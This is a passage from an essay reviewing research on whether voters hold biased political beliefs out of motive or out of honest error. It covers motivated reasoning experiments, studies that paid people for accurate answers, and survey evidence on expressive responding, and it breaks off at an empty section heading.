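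If people believe things out of loyalty, their beliefs should follow their group's, even when the group adopts a less comforting one. Hannon and de Ridder describe an experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (2003), who showed people a very generous welfare programme and a very harsh one. Democrats and Republicans alike approved of whichever programme Cohen told them their party supported, but denied that the party label had influenced them. Many Republican voters likewise moved from free trade to protectionism during Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

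A belief would probably not stop being comforting as soon as a party changed its position, so these reversals count against explanations based only on comfort. But they do not show that loyalty was the motive. Someone who knows little about welfare policy may reasonably trust her party's judgement, as Downs's voters did to save time. Also, Cohen measured approval of a policy, and people can approve of a policy without having false beliefs about its effects.

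If the main reward for a belief is showing loyalty to a group, people who talk about politics with friends and colleagues should be more biased than people who keep their views to themselves. Talking about politics should make no difference if the main reward is self-image. Loyalty would also explain why education does not always reduce bias, since someone who can better defend her group's position has more to offer the group. Bénabou and Tirole cite findings by Kahan and colleagues that people who were better with numbers rationalised more on charged issues such as climate change and gun control, though less on neutral ones.

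### Can anyone choose to be wrong?

All these accounts assume that people can hold beliefs partly for the benefits those beliefs bring. The political scientist Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman reject this assumption in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* (2008). They argue that holding an opinion means thinking it correct, so nobody can knowingly hold a false one. In their view, Caplan's theory contradicts itself if he means that voters knowingly choose error. If he means that they do it unknowingly, he has only described mistaken people, and ordinary ignorance explains their mistakes.

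Friedman had already argued in his Cato Unbound essay that most people have no high standards of reasoning to relax. He wrote that in twenty years of editing scholars and thirty of talking politics with other people, he had met only a handful who considered objections to their own views with an open mind. He added that people understandably find economics difficult, because human minds evolved among hunter-gatherers, who had no economies to theorise about.

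In *Reply to My Critics*, Caplan first answers the logical objection. Saying "X is true and X is false" is a contradiction, but reporting that one believes both is not. He adds that we are not conscious of most of our beliefs at any given moment. His example is a soldier who believes that death in a holy war leads to paradise. Holding that belief is safe in the mosque but could kill him on the battlefield, where he is more likely to attend to another of his beliefs, that charging the enemy leads to death. Caplan takes the example from Mosca, who noted that most such soldiers, when losing, preferred defeat to dying and going to heaven.

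Caplan's comparison with drunk driving is more persuasive, because it does not require anyone to believe two contradictory things. A drunk driver does not intend to crash, but he chooses to drink and drive knowing that this makes a crash more likely, so harsher penalties can reduce drunken crashes. Similarly, a person may never decide to believe something false, but she may jump to conclusions or refuse to listen to criticism that upsets her. She may do this less when being wrong would have worse consequences for her.

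Jon Elster and Hélène Landemore raised a related objection in the same journal. They argue that a voter who supports a generous policy in order to feel generous cannot admit this to herself, or the feeling would disappear, though they allow that people can deceive themselves. Caplan replies that his argument works as long as self-deception responds to incentives, whether or not anyone can consciously choose to be irrational. This seems right, so settling the dispute requires evidence about whether self-deception does respond to incentives.

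Bennett and Friedman also say that a voter cannot refuse to weigh other people's arguments fairly unless she knows what those arguments are. Caplan replies that she could then remain blameless by never listening to anyone who disagrees, which he calls intellectual negligence. He thinks that a person who has not heard the arguments should have no firm opinion, and that adults know enough to see this. For example, everyone knows that children tend to adopt their parents' religion, so anyone can suspect that her own convictions are an accident of upbringing. In an earlier reply in Cato Unbound (2006), he asked Friedman how he would classify someone who hastily accepts what she would like to be true but is sceptical of what she would not.

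Caplan argues convincingly that voters are overconfident, but less convincingly that their overconfidence is a sign that they want their beliefs. People can know that upbringing shapes religion and never think to apply the point to their own politics, and they don't need a motive to fail to reflect in this way.

Bénabou and Tirole propose several signs that distinguish motivated beliefs from honest mistakes. Motivated errors should lean towards what the person wants. For example, if insecure people simply looked for confirmation of what they already thought, they would read mixed feedback as proof of their failings, but most people find a flattering interpretation. Education and intelligence should not reliably reduce motivated errors. People should also get angry when others challenge their motivated beliefs, whereas someone who is merely mistaken should welcome the correction.

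Anger is the least reliable of these signs. A voter may get angry because she thinks her opponent is lying or cruel, and she may think so only because she doesn't know the opponent's reasons. Errors that change direction when a person's interests change would be harder for Friedman to explain. Donald Wittman, an economist who has defended voters against Caplan, grants in *Reply to Caplan* that people are more likely to be irrational or uninformed when the consequences for them are small, but adds that the two are often hard to tell apart.

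Bennett and Friedman make a better point about elites. If people are dogmatic because their opinions have no consequences, those with the most influence should be the least dogmatic. Yet the best-informed people are often the most ideological, and Pakistani judges, whose rulings had consequences, banned interest payments. Caplan concedes that the most extreme fanatics usually belong to the elite, and that his model does not specifically predict this. He compares them with fundamentalist theologians, who must be unusually devout to keep believing in the literal truth of the Bible after so much education. Loyalty explains the pattern more directly, because an activist or a judge who changes her mind may risk losing colleagues and her reputation, while an ordinary voter may risk only her neighbours' good opinion.

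Hannon and de Ridder cite Bernard Williams's argument that we cannot believe things at will, however convenient it would be. If a friend offers you a fortune to believe that it is raining, you will still see the sun when you look out of the window. But you can choose whether to look. Caplan's five steps require only this indirect control, over how carefully a person checks a claim and when she stops. Bénabou and Tirole point out that she will remain too optimistic even if she knows that she tends to forget bad news, because she will discount her optimism somewhat but cannot recover exactly what she forgot.

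Alternatively, some political convictions may not be beliefs at all. Hannon and de Ridder suggest that a voter may accept a claim, which in the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's sense means adopting a policy of treating it as true, often for practical reasons. Unlike belief, acceptance is voluntary. Other cases may fall between belief and disbelief, as when a driver reads that a bridge is closed and later sets off towards it out of habit. The Republicans who changed their minds about trade might fit either description. If many voters are like this, the objection about the will no longer applies to them, but they are also less like Caplan's protectionist, who sincerely thinks tariffs enrich her country, and more like Brennan and Lomasky's expressive voters.

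### Why voters are not more deluded

Cowen has the opposite worry, that Caplan's theory predicts more irrationality than we see. He is amazed that the public is as sensible as it is, in a passage that Robin Hanson, another George Mason economist, quotes in the Overcoming Bias post *Myth of the Rational Academic*. Many people believe in astrology, but few want their leaders to govern by it. If a voter loses nothing by holding irrational political beliefs, Cowen asks, what stops voters from adopting so many that the results are dire?

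Hanson suggests that our world may already be in a dire state compared with a world of rational voters. He adds that Cowen may find the public sensible only because he shares some of its errors, so their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

Caplan's own model contains a different answer to the charge that irrationality must be unlimited when it does the believer no harm. A diner who hates Italian food will not gorge on pizza even at an all-you-can-eat buffet. Likewise, a voter who would get no pleasure from believing that the stars should determine interest rates will not believe it, even if the belief would do her no harm. Bea stopped at ten units for the same reason. But this answer means that the model cannot predict how irrational voters will be, because Caplan can explain any level of irrationality afterwards by saying that voters had that much appetite for it. The model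 can be tested only through its claim that people become less biased as their false beliefs do them more harm.

Cowen thinks the missing factor is conformity, which both encourages and limits political irrationality. That fits the view that people hold beliefs out of loyalty. A voter gains no friends from a delusion that no one else shares, and may lose some, so she has reason to keep her errors within what people around her accept.

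But conformity does not limit a bias that the whole group shares. Bénabou and Tirole warn that people who share a distorted belief may strengthen it in one another until an entire firm or country ignores a serious risk. They cite surveys of American homeowners during the housing booms of 1988 and 2003, in which 90 per cent expected local house prices to rise over the next several years. On average, owners expected their own homes to gain between 9 and 15 per cent a year for a decade. The owners may simply have assumed that recent price rises would continue, but having a great deal of their own money at stake did not make them cautious.

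In remarks quoted at Econlib (2007), Cowen also says that voters in many northern European countries are less irrational and make a much greater effort to find the truth and vote on it. He gives no measurements. If he is right, the difference can't come from how much a voter personally loses by being wrong, because a single vote is almost as unlikely to matter in Denmark as in the United States. Northern Europeans may have different tastes, or they may live among people who respect voters for checking the facts. In the second case, the wish for approval, which leads some groups into error, would make these voters more accurate.

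## How people arrive at the political beliefs they prefer

Caplan's theory depends on people steering their beliefs indirectly, through how they handle evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people search for, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want. They come to believe it sincerely and usually think they have been fair, so they aren't lying.

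### How a wish can bend a belief

Suppose a man who owns several guns would like to believe that stricter gun laws do not prevent murders. He mostly reads magazines written by people who agree with him. When he reads a study that found gun laws save lives, he looks for flaws, and because nearly every study has some, he finds them. He accepts an equally flawed study with the opposite result at face value, and a year later it is the one he remembers. He can do all this without knowingly deceiving himself, and the evidence he ends up with could persuade even someone who did not share his preference.

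Voters may reach a verdict before they examine any evidence. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) argue that most political names and ideas have feelings attached to them, which come to mind before facts do. Someone who hears Hillary Clinton's name, for example, feels liking or dislike before consciously recalling that Clinton was a senator. That feeling then guides what evidence the person looks for and how hard they argue against what they find. On this view, people try to be objective and often fail without noticing.

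The evidence on memory comes mostly from outside politics. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite experiments in which people recalled good news about their own intelligence tests, investments or generosity better than bad news. Voters may similarly forget unwelcome facts about tariffs, but tariffs matter less to most people's pride than their intelligence test results.

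### The classic experiments

Taber and Lodge tested the other steps on 262 students in two experiments, using gun control and affirmative action (policies that favour disadvantaged groups in hiring and admissions). In one task, students saw a grid of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or a group campaigning against handguns, and could open eight. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students. Even so, the third of students who knew most about politics took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups on their own side. Knowledgeable opponents of gun control opened six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

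In a second task, every student read the same eight arguments, four on each side, and rated their strength. Taber and Lodge again asked them to set their feelings aside, but students with strong views or much political knowledge rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. They also spent 25 to 50 per cent longer reading arguments they disagreed with. When Taber and Lodge asked students in the second experiment to write down their thoughts, the students wrote far more about the arguments they disagreed with, and nearly all of those thoughts were objections.

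Both tasks left many students with more extreme attitudes. Among the most knowledgeable third, attitudes to affirmative action were about 27 per cent more extreme after the students read the balanced set of arguments. Students who had rated the two sides even-handedly did not become more extreme. However, these comparisons involve groups of about forty students, all from one university.

Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 American experiments with 18,815 participants. In each, people evaluated information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics. For example, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of a study whose results favoured the death penalty in one version and counted against it in the other. The average correlation between how well the information suited people and how favourably they judged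 it was 0.245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If you picked one rating of welcome information and one of unwelcome information at random, the welcome one would be higher about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255, although Democrats and Republicans in a separate survey each thought the other side was much more biased. The effect varied so much that Ditto and colleagues estimate the true correlation in a new experiment could lie anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.5. The effect was also about half as large in unpublished studies (0.139) as in published ones (0.266), so the published record probably exaggerates the bias somewhat.

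### Honest people also rate the same evidence differently

These experiments show that people judge welcome evidence more favourably, but not that they do so because it is welcome. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two most common designs cannot establish this cause. In one, researchers keep a study's methods fixed and switch its result, which also changes how well the study fits what the reader already believed. In the other, they keep a policy fixed and switch the party that endorses it, which also changes whose judgement the reader can rely on.

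Dora and Emil are hypothetical voters who have no preference about what is true. Dora thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a gun law cuts crime, and Emil thinks the chance is 20 per cent. Both assume that half of all studies are sound and get the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and that the other half are so flawed that their results are random, with either answer equally likely. They then read a study which found that the law cuts crime.

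Dora uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability using new evidence. She gives a sound study a 74 per cent chance of producing this result, which is the chance that the law works and the study is right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) plus the chance that the law fails and the study is wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02). A flawed study would produce it 50 per cent of the time. She thought sound and flawed studies were equally common, so the chance that this one is sound is 74 / (74 + 50), or about 60 per cent. Emil gives a sound study only a 26 per cent chance of producing this result, so he puts the chance that this one is sound at 26 / (26 + 50), or about 34 per cent.

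| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the law works, before reading | 80% | 20% |
| Trust in a study that found the law works | 60% | 34% |
| Belief after reading that study | 90% | 37% |
| Trust in a study that found the law fails | 34% | 60% |
| Belief after reading that study instead | 63% | 10% |

Dora and Emil each trust a study 26 points more when it agrees with them, so a researcher who switched the results would record a large partisan bias in both. Ditto and colleagues thought that asking people to judge a study's quality rather than its conclusion made the innocent explanation less plausible. That does not help here, because Dora and Emil disagree about the study's quality. A surprising result is a reason to suspect the method, as when a bathroom scale shows that you have lost ten kilos overnight.

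Experiments that change which party endorses a policy have the same problem, because people may sincerely trust their party's judgement, as the subjects of Cohen's welfare experiment perhaps did.

Polarisation after balanced reading is harder to explain without bias. If Dora and Emil each read one study on each side, Dora would stay at 80 per cent and Emil at 20. But Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students moved further apart. They may have recalled old arguments while they read, but those arguments weren't new evidence. Their result is therefore stronger evidence of bias than the ratings are, despite the small groups.

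### Thaler's test

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment for *The Fake News Effect* (2022) in which prior beliefs could not explain the results. He asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate for 2008, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each subject gave a median guess, a number she thought was as likely to be too high as too low. She then saw a message saying either that the answer was higher than her guess or that it was lower. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and she estimated the chance that it came from True News.

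Suppose a subject guesses 50, thinking the answer is equally likely to be above or below that, and then receives a message that the answer is greater. True News sends this message if the answer is above 50, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below 50. By her own estimate, each source was equally likely to send it, so the message gives her no reason to trust its source more or less. This holds whatever she believed before and wherever she learned it, because the message is built around her own guess. If Republicans put more trust in "greater", which makes Obama's record look worse, and Democrats put more trust in "less", the likely cause is that each group trusts what it wants to be true.

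Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Of 1,300 people who finished, 987 passed attention checks, and 897 of those preferred one party. Nine topics were political, including crime, refugees, racial discrimination, climate change and gun laws. Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points). The gap appeared clearly on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Participants trusted welcome messages about 4 points more than messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, and unwelcome messages about 5 points less. They showed this bias even though accurate answers improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

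Subjects also trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones on political topics, but not on neutral ones. This follows from the design, because a false message always points away from the truth. It tells someone who guessed too high that the answer is even higher, and people who guessed too high tended to want a high answer.

Thaler considered several other explanations. Subjects might have misunderstood what a median is, but the results were similar among those whose stated ranges were symmetrical around their guess. They might have given answers that favoured their party without believing them. In that case their first guesses would already have favoured the party, and they would have had no reason to shift afterwards, yet subjects allowed a second guess moved more readily in their party's direction. It is harder to rule out that people guess hastily at first and reach their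 real, more partisan opinion only when the message makes them think again. Subjects spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, but this is only indirect evidence against that explanation. A second experiment a year later, with its hypotheses registered in advance, gave the same results.

The 9-point gap is modest, but differences in how far subjects trusted Republican-friendly over Democrat-friendly messages accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in their political beliefs, compared with 7 per cent for age, sex, race, education, income, religion and home state together. Thaler also reports that on non-political questions, the wish to think well of the world had a negligible effect on people's reasoning. This suggests that people hold political beliefs more out of loyalty than for comfort.

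Other people can take advantage of the bias. In Thaler (2023), *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, some participants knew the right answer to a political question and chose whether to send another participant a true or a false message. When Thaler paid senders for seeming truthful, they sent about a third more false messages, because they told receivers what suited the receivers' party. The receivers did not become more suspicious. So voters may receive many flattering falsehoods without looking for them.

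### When the motive switches on

Thaler's experiment can't show how much motives distort ordinary political learning, because real news does not consist of messages about one's own median guess. Little and Nunnari looked for a test that would work with real arguments, based on the idea that an honest reasoner should reach the same belief from the same two pieces of information, whichever comes first. A partisan who knows her party's position before she reads an argument can dismiss the argument if it is unwelcome, but if she learns the position only afterwards, it is too late to read selectively.

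Little and Nunnari showed 1,500 Americans real ballot proposals, such as a 2024 plan to let voters in Colorado rank candidates in order of preference. Each participant saw, in random order, which politicians supported the proposal and one argument for or against it. Endorsements moved people's support more than twice as much as an argument in favour did, but seeing the endorsements first did not increase their effect. Little and Nunnari found no sign of motivated reasoning here, either in participants' opinions or in what participants remembered.

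In a second experiment they left out political parties and assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposal. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12 per cent. Little and Nunnari suggest that motivated reasoning comes more from arguing than from belonging to a party, and that politicians and activists may therefore be more prone to it than ordinary voters. Critics of Caplan have asked why the most dogmatic people are often the most influential, and a habit of arguing would be one reason.

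Their first result is compatible with Thaler's. They chose proposals that had supporters in both parties and that many participants had probably never heard of, whereas Thaler's subjects had known their parties' positions on crime and refugees for years. Also, varying the order of information can only reveal a motive that the endorsement itself creates. A gun owner who already fears a gun law will read an argument for it sceptically whether or not he has seen the list of supporters.

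Motivated reasoning about politics is real, but much of what older experiments recorded may have been honest disagreement. The bias seems strongest on topics that parties have long fought over, and weak or absent on unfamiliar ones.

### Are people who are good with numbers more biased?

Dan Kahan and three colleagues reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) that the people with the best reasoning skills were the most biased, which suggests that people cannot simply reason their way out of these errors. They gave people a table of results that is easy to misread. Suppose, for example, that 200 patients who used a skin cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 who did not use it got better and 20 got worse. The cream probably does harm, because only 71 per cent of users got better, against 83 per cent of the others. It can seem to work because more users than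 non-users recovered.

Kahan and his colleagues asked people to interpret a table of figures. When the table was about a skin treatment, people who were good with numbers did much better than others. When the same figures were about a ban on guns, people's answers followed their politics, and the gap between the two sides was widest among those who were best with numbers. The researchers concluded that skilled people work through the figures when they dislike the answer a quick reading suggests, and stop early when they like it. Caplan similarly says that people keep careful reasoning on standby, but in his account they use it when a mistake would hurt them, rather than when an answer is unwelcome.

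Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration. Politics again affected their answers, but the more numerate participants were no more divided than the rest. Persson and colleagues published their plan before collecting data, and their study, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), did not reproduce the original finding. A guest post on Kahan's website, *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether an earlier failed replication, by Ballarini and Sloman, had repeated the original study convincingly. But *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article on Kahan's theory, lists four failures to find such effects, as well as a 2023 experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues that took account of criticisms of earlier replications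 and also found no such effect.

Bénabou and Tirole based part of their case for motivated beliefs on the claim that numerate people are more biased, but that claim now looks doubtful. This doubt does not show that numeracy protects people from bias, since numeracy may make little difference.

### What happens when people hear good arguments

If voters keep beliefs because they enjoy them, better arguments should do little to change them. Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether arguments work, because they give believers a villain and the satisfaction of seeing what others miss. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their reasons. An AI model then responded to those reasons in a short written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth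 on average and was still down two months later.

Answering a believer's own reasons probably matters, because she can dismiss a general rebuttal that misses what convinced her. *The Fairest Test* is a researcher's account of experiments that used counterarguments tailored to each participant's deeply held views. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, but vitriolic ones made them more extreme, as we would expect from motivated reasoning. Anger may itself make people think like someone defending a side.

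People also rely less on their party's position when they learn more about the policy itself, according to two large experiments in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Cognitive Effort and Policy Information on Party Cue Influence* (Tappin and McKay, 2026). Thinking harder did not have this effect on its own. These results are some evidence against the idea that voters go wrong mainly because they don't bother to think, and they fit Downs's view that voters lack facts.

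These findings rule out a strong version of Caplan's theory, in which voters who lose nothing by being wrong ignore every argument against their beliefs. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which voters respond to evidence but give extra weight to the side they prefer, as in Thaler's model. Belief fell by a fifth, so most of it remained. The conversations were also private, so nobody risked a friend's disapproval by changing their mind, and the participants had agreed to take part, whereas people outside the study can leave such a conversation.

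A voter who would be persuaded by a good argument may still never hear one. Downs's explanation is that she has no reason to look for it, and Caplan's is that she would rather not find it. Taber and Lodge's experiment helps to separate these explanations. Students opened hidden arguments from a grid, and opening one from the other side took no more effort than opening one from their own. Knowledgeable students still chose their own side about three times out of four. Some of them surely thought that side more trustworthy, but they had reason to read the other, since they expected to explain both.

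## Whether bias shrinks when being wrong costs money

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, interviewers for a national survey asked Americans how unemployment had changed since 1980. It had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013), in *You Cannot be Serious*, compare this with a survey from 1996, when Bill Clinton was president. The budget deficit had shrunk sharply, and Republicans were less willing than Democrats to say so.

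These people lost nothing by answering wrongly. If Caplan is right, that is why they did, and they would have been more accurate if errors had been expensive. Thaler's subjects stayed biased even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. A small reward therefore does not eliminate bias, but it may reduce it. To test this, researchers ask everyone the same questions and randomly choose who gets paid for correct answers.

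However, people may give survey answers that are more partisan than their actual beliefs, which is called expressive responding. For example, a Democrat may know that unemployment fell under Reagan but not want to say anything good about him. Paying her for correct answers might make her more honest without changing what she believes.

### Paying for right answers

In the best-known test, *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions in an internet survey in October 2008. The questions covered subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. Respondents had 20 seconds per question, and the analysis covered the 419 who called themselves Democrats or Republicans. About half of the respondents earned another entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate with each right answer, which made each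 right answer worth about 17 cents.

Bullock and colleagues scored every answer from 0, the most Republican, to 1, the most Democratic. On the eight questions where unpaid Democrats and Republicans clearly disagreed, the average gap between the parties was 11.8 per cent of the scale among unpaid people and 5.3 per cent among those who could win the prize, a fall of 55 per cent. People who could win the prize did no better than unpaid people on two obscure questions, about the price of gold and the year Bangladesh became independent, so they were probably not looking up the answers.

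To explain why some of the gap remained, Bullock and colleagues use a simple model in which a respondent gets satisfaction worth 1 from giving the true answer, I from winning the prize, and c from giving the answer that flatters her party. She thinks the flattering answer has a probability p of being right and the only other answer has a probability 1 − p. The flattering answer is worth (1 + I) × p + c to her and the other is worth (1 + I) × (1 − p), so she gives the flattering one if c is at least (1 + I) × (1 − 2p).

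If a Democrat thinks the answer that flatters her party has a 30 per cent chance of being right, p is 0.3. With no prize for a correct answer, she gives the flattering one if c, the value she places on cheering for her party relative to telling the truth, is at least 0.4. If the prize is worth as much to her as telling the truth, c must be at least 0.8. But if she has no idea which answer is right, p is 0.5 and the threshold is zero, however large the prize, because switching answers would not improve her odds.

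To find out how many people were in that position, Bullock and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2012 with 795 party supporters recruited on Mechanical Turk. They offered one group between 10 cents and $1 for each right answer. A second group got the same offer, but could instead choose "don't know" and earn between a fifth and a third of the amount for a right answer. A third group received 50 cents whatever they answered.

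| What people were paid for | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Fall compared with flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part (flat fee) | 14.5% of the scale | |
| Right answers | 5.8% | 60% |
| Right answers and "don't know" | 2.8% | 80% |

People who could earn money for "don't know" chose it for 48 per cent of their answers. To give any other answer, they moved a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a blind guess would win about one time in five. Even when "don't know" paid only a fifth of the prize for a correct answer, people chose it 46 per cent of the time. Those who chose it then must have thought they were hardly more likely to be right than if they guessed blindly.

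Bullock and colleagues placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale, whichever party the person supported, so the last fall in the gap is partly a result of their scoring. Even so, people may have been unwilling to risk a few cents on nearly half of the answers they gave in ordinary conditions. They lost confidence easily, as people did when Caplan offered them bets.

A prize of 10 cents reduced the gap by 56 per cent, and a prize of $1 reduced it by 80 per cent. Bea, the voter with near-neoclassical demand for irrationality, would respond to such small prizes in the same way. However, the 75-cent prize reduced the gap less than the 10-cent prize did, and the difference between the effects of the 10-cent and $1 prizes could easily be due to chance.

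In two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008, Prior and colleagues paid some people $1 or $2 for each right answer about the economy. The payment roughly halved the partisan gap in answers. In 2008 they also told an unpaid group, in red type, that accurate answers were really important for the research. This roughly halved the gap too.

That result makes it harder to treat these experiments as a measure of how people respond when being wrong costs money. The request did not change what a wrong answer cost, so if it worked as well as $2, the money may have worked mostly by signaling that the researchers wanted the truth. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as requests for an opinion unless they have some indication otherwise.

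### Answering alone or by majority vote

In *Partisan bias and expressive voting* (2018), the economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews asked Democrats and Republicans the same factual questions under two payment rules. Some participants answered individually and earned a bonus if they were right. Others voted in small groups, a setting closer to an election, and every member earned the bonus if a majority was right.

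Robbett and Matthews (2020) describe the experiment in *The partisan pandemic*. They ran it online in May and June 2016, with multiple-choice questions on subjects including climate change, immigration and police shootings. Each question had an objectively correct answer. For example, they asked how much the average global temperature had changed, rather than how serious climate change was.

A wrong answer costs less in a group vote because one vote usually doesn't decide the result. In a group of nine, the size that Robbett and Matthews used in a later study, one member's vote is decisive only if the other eight split four against four. That happens about 27 per cent of the time if each of the eight is as likely to be right as wrong, and about 14 per cent of the time if each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. A person who knows the right answer but gives the wrong one would expect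 to lose a full $1 bonus when answering alone, but at most about 27 cents when voting.

People who voted in groups of nine were much more partisan than people who answered alone, although the questions were identical and everyone could earn money. People who answered alone were also far more likely than voters to be right when the correct answer was unwelcome to their party. The difference between voting and answering alone was larger for Republicans than for Democrats. A vote in a group of nine matters millions of times more than a vote in a presidential election, so if a small loss of influence has this effect, real voters may have even less reason to resist an answer they like.

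In some versions of the experiment, participants could also see information that sometimes contradicted their party's view. This information narrowed partisan gaps and made answers more accurate, especially when it was free. When participants had to pay for it, they generally chose to remain uninformed, as Downs would expect. The effect of free information is harder to reconcile with Caplan's idea that voters avoid the truth, because someone who wanted to keep an illusion should have ignored it. But the gap didn't disappear, so some participants may have ignored the free information.

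Robbett and Matthews believe that participants mostly agreed about the facts and used their votes to affirm their party. They suggest that expressive voting may have changed the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, since later polls found about as many regretful Leave voters as the margin of victory. This is weak evidence, because voters may have come to regret their choice after learning something new, and we can't tell from polls taken after a close result what they believed when they voted.

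### Lying, biased inference and honest error

A Democrat who said in 1988 that unemployment had risen might have known that it had fallen and lied to show her dislike of Reagan. Or she may have had no figure in mind and worked out an answer on the spot. Because she disliked Reagan, she remembered the factory that closed but not the cousin who found a job. In that case she would have believed her answer, even though it came from biased inference. She may also have made an honest error by faithfully reporting the only news she had come across, which was bad.

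Making wrong answers cost money should discourage a respondent from lying. It may also reduce biased inference if it makes her search her memory more fairly. It can't correct honest errors, because in those cases she has no better information to report.

Voters in Caplan's theory are sincere, so the theory requires their inference to be biased in a way that responds to incentives. If they were lying, Caplan would be wrong about what they believe, and Brennan and Lomasky's expressive voting would describe them better. If they were honestly mistaken, Downs or Friedman would be right, and making errors cost more money would change little in the short run.

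Caplan welcomed the results of Bullock and colleagues, who found larger effects than he had expected, but he did not accept their explanation. He concedes that the results are consistent with partisans lying, but thinks it more likely that they believe their answers and become more disciplined when mistakes cost them money. He finds it hard to imagine so many self-righteous people deliberately deceiving anyone. This argument rests on introspection, and the experiments give no reason to prefer his explanation.

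Caplan also disputes Bullock and colleagues' conclusion that the results are good news for democracy. They reason that if Democrats and Republicans privately agree on the facts, voters can still judge a government by its record. Caplan replies that nobody pays voters for being right, so an election resembles the unpaid condition, and it does not matter whether partisan bias comes from lying or from irrationality.

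Caplan's reply is only partly convincing, because answering a survey is different from voting. A Democrat who tells an interviewer that unemployment rose under Reagan may still take account of the fall when she votes. Unpaid answers do predict voting intentions better than paid ones. In the 2008 experiment, a typical difference in how favourable people's answers were to the Democrats went with a 22-point difference in the chance that they intended to vote for Barack Obama when the answers were unpaid, and 13 points when they were paid. But this could mean either that people vote on their biased beliefs or that they shape their survey answers to fit the vote they have already chosen. Robbett and Matthews's voting experiment supports Caplan more directly, since its participants became more partisan when voting, whatever they privately believed.

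The distinction still matters for remedies. People who already know the facts will not vote differently because someone explains them.

Some people certainly lie in surveys. In 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15 per cent of Republicans picked Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. Other researchers asked registered voters in Florida whether they usually voted by post or in person, and checked the answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Republicans who usually voted by post said that they voted in person. These answers are hard to explain as errors of judgement, although people can forget how they voted.

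### The evidence from 44 studies

Matthew Graham, a political scientist at Temple University, assembled the original data from 44 American studies of expressive responding, with about 71,000 respondents and 250,000 answers. The studies used payment, requests for honesty and other techniques to make answers less partisan. The average answers of Democrats and Republicans differed by 19 per cent of the answer scale without these techniques and by 14 per cent with them, a difference about a quarter smaller.

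Payment worked better than most techniques and removed about a third of the gap, well below the 55 to 60 per cent that Bullock and colleagues found. Their 55 per cent figure may be slightly too high because they analysed only questions on which the parties clearly disagreed, and some of those gaps were probably large by chance. Requests for honesty reduced the gap by only about 2 per cent of the scale, compared with about 6 per cent for payment. Money therefore seems to have some effect beyond that of asking for honesty, although the studies of requests and payments differ in their topics and questions.

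Graham's data also show that the parties agree on much despite partisan bias. People in different parties disagree about how fast unemployment is rising, for example, but both know that the unemployment rate is nearer to 5 per cent than to 50. When Democrats gave a high answer to a question, Republicans usually did too. Across 242 questions, the correlation between the two parties' average answers was 0.81 without treatment and 0.86 with it.

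The treatments reduced the gap by 21 per cent among strong partisans, 27 per cent among weak ones and 17 per cent among people who merely leaned towards a party, with no clear difference between the groups. Yet if people lie to support their side, those who care most about it should lie most. Biased inference predicts the same pattern, since a stronger attachment should bias a person's reasoning more. Education made no clear difference either, though educated people should know better which answers flatter their party.

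This poses some difficulty for both explanations. Payment may work partly by making people attend to the question. A bored respondent may give whatever answer her party loyalty suggests, even if she is not a fanatic. That would resemble the laziness Caplan describes, but it would be weak evidence of how much she wants to hold the belief.

### When payment does not close the gap

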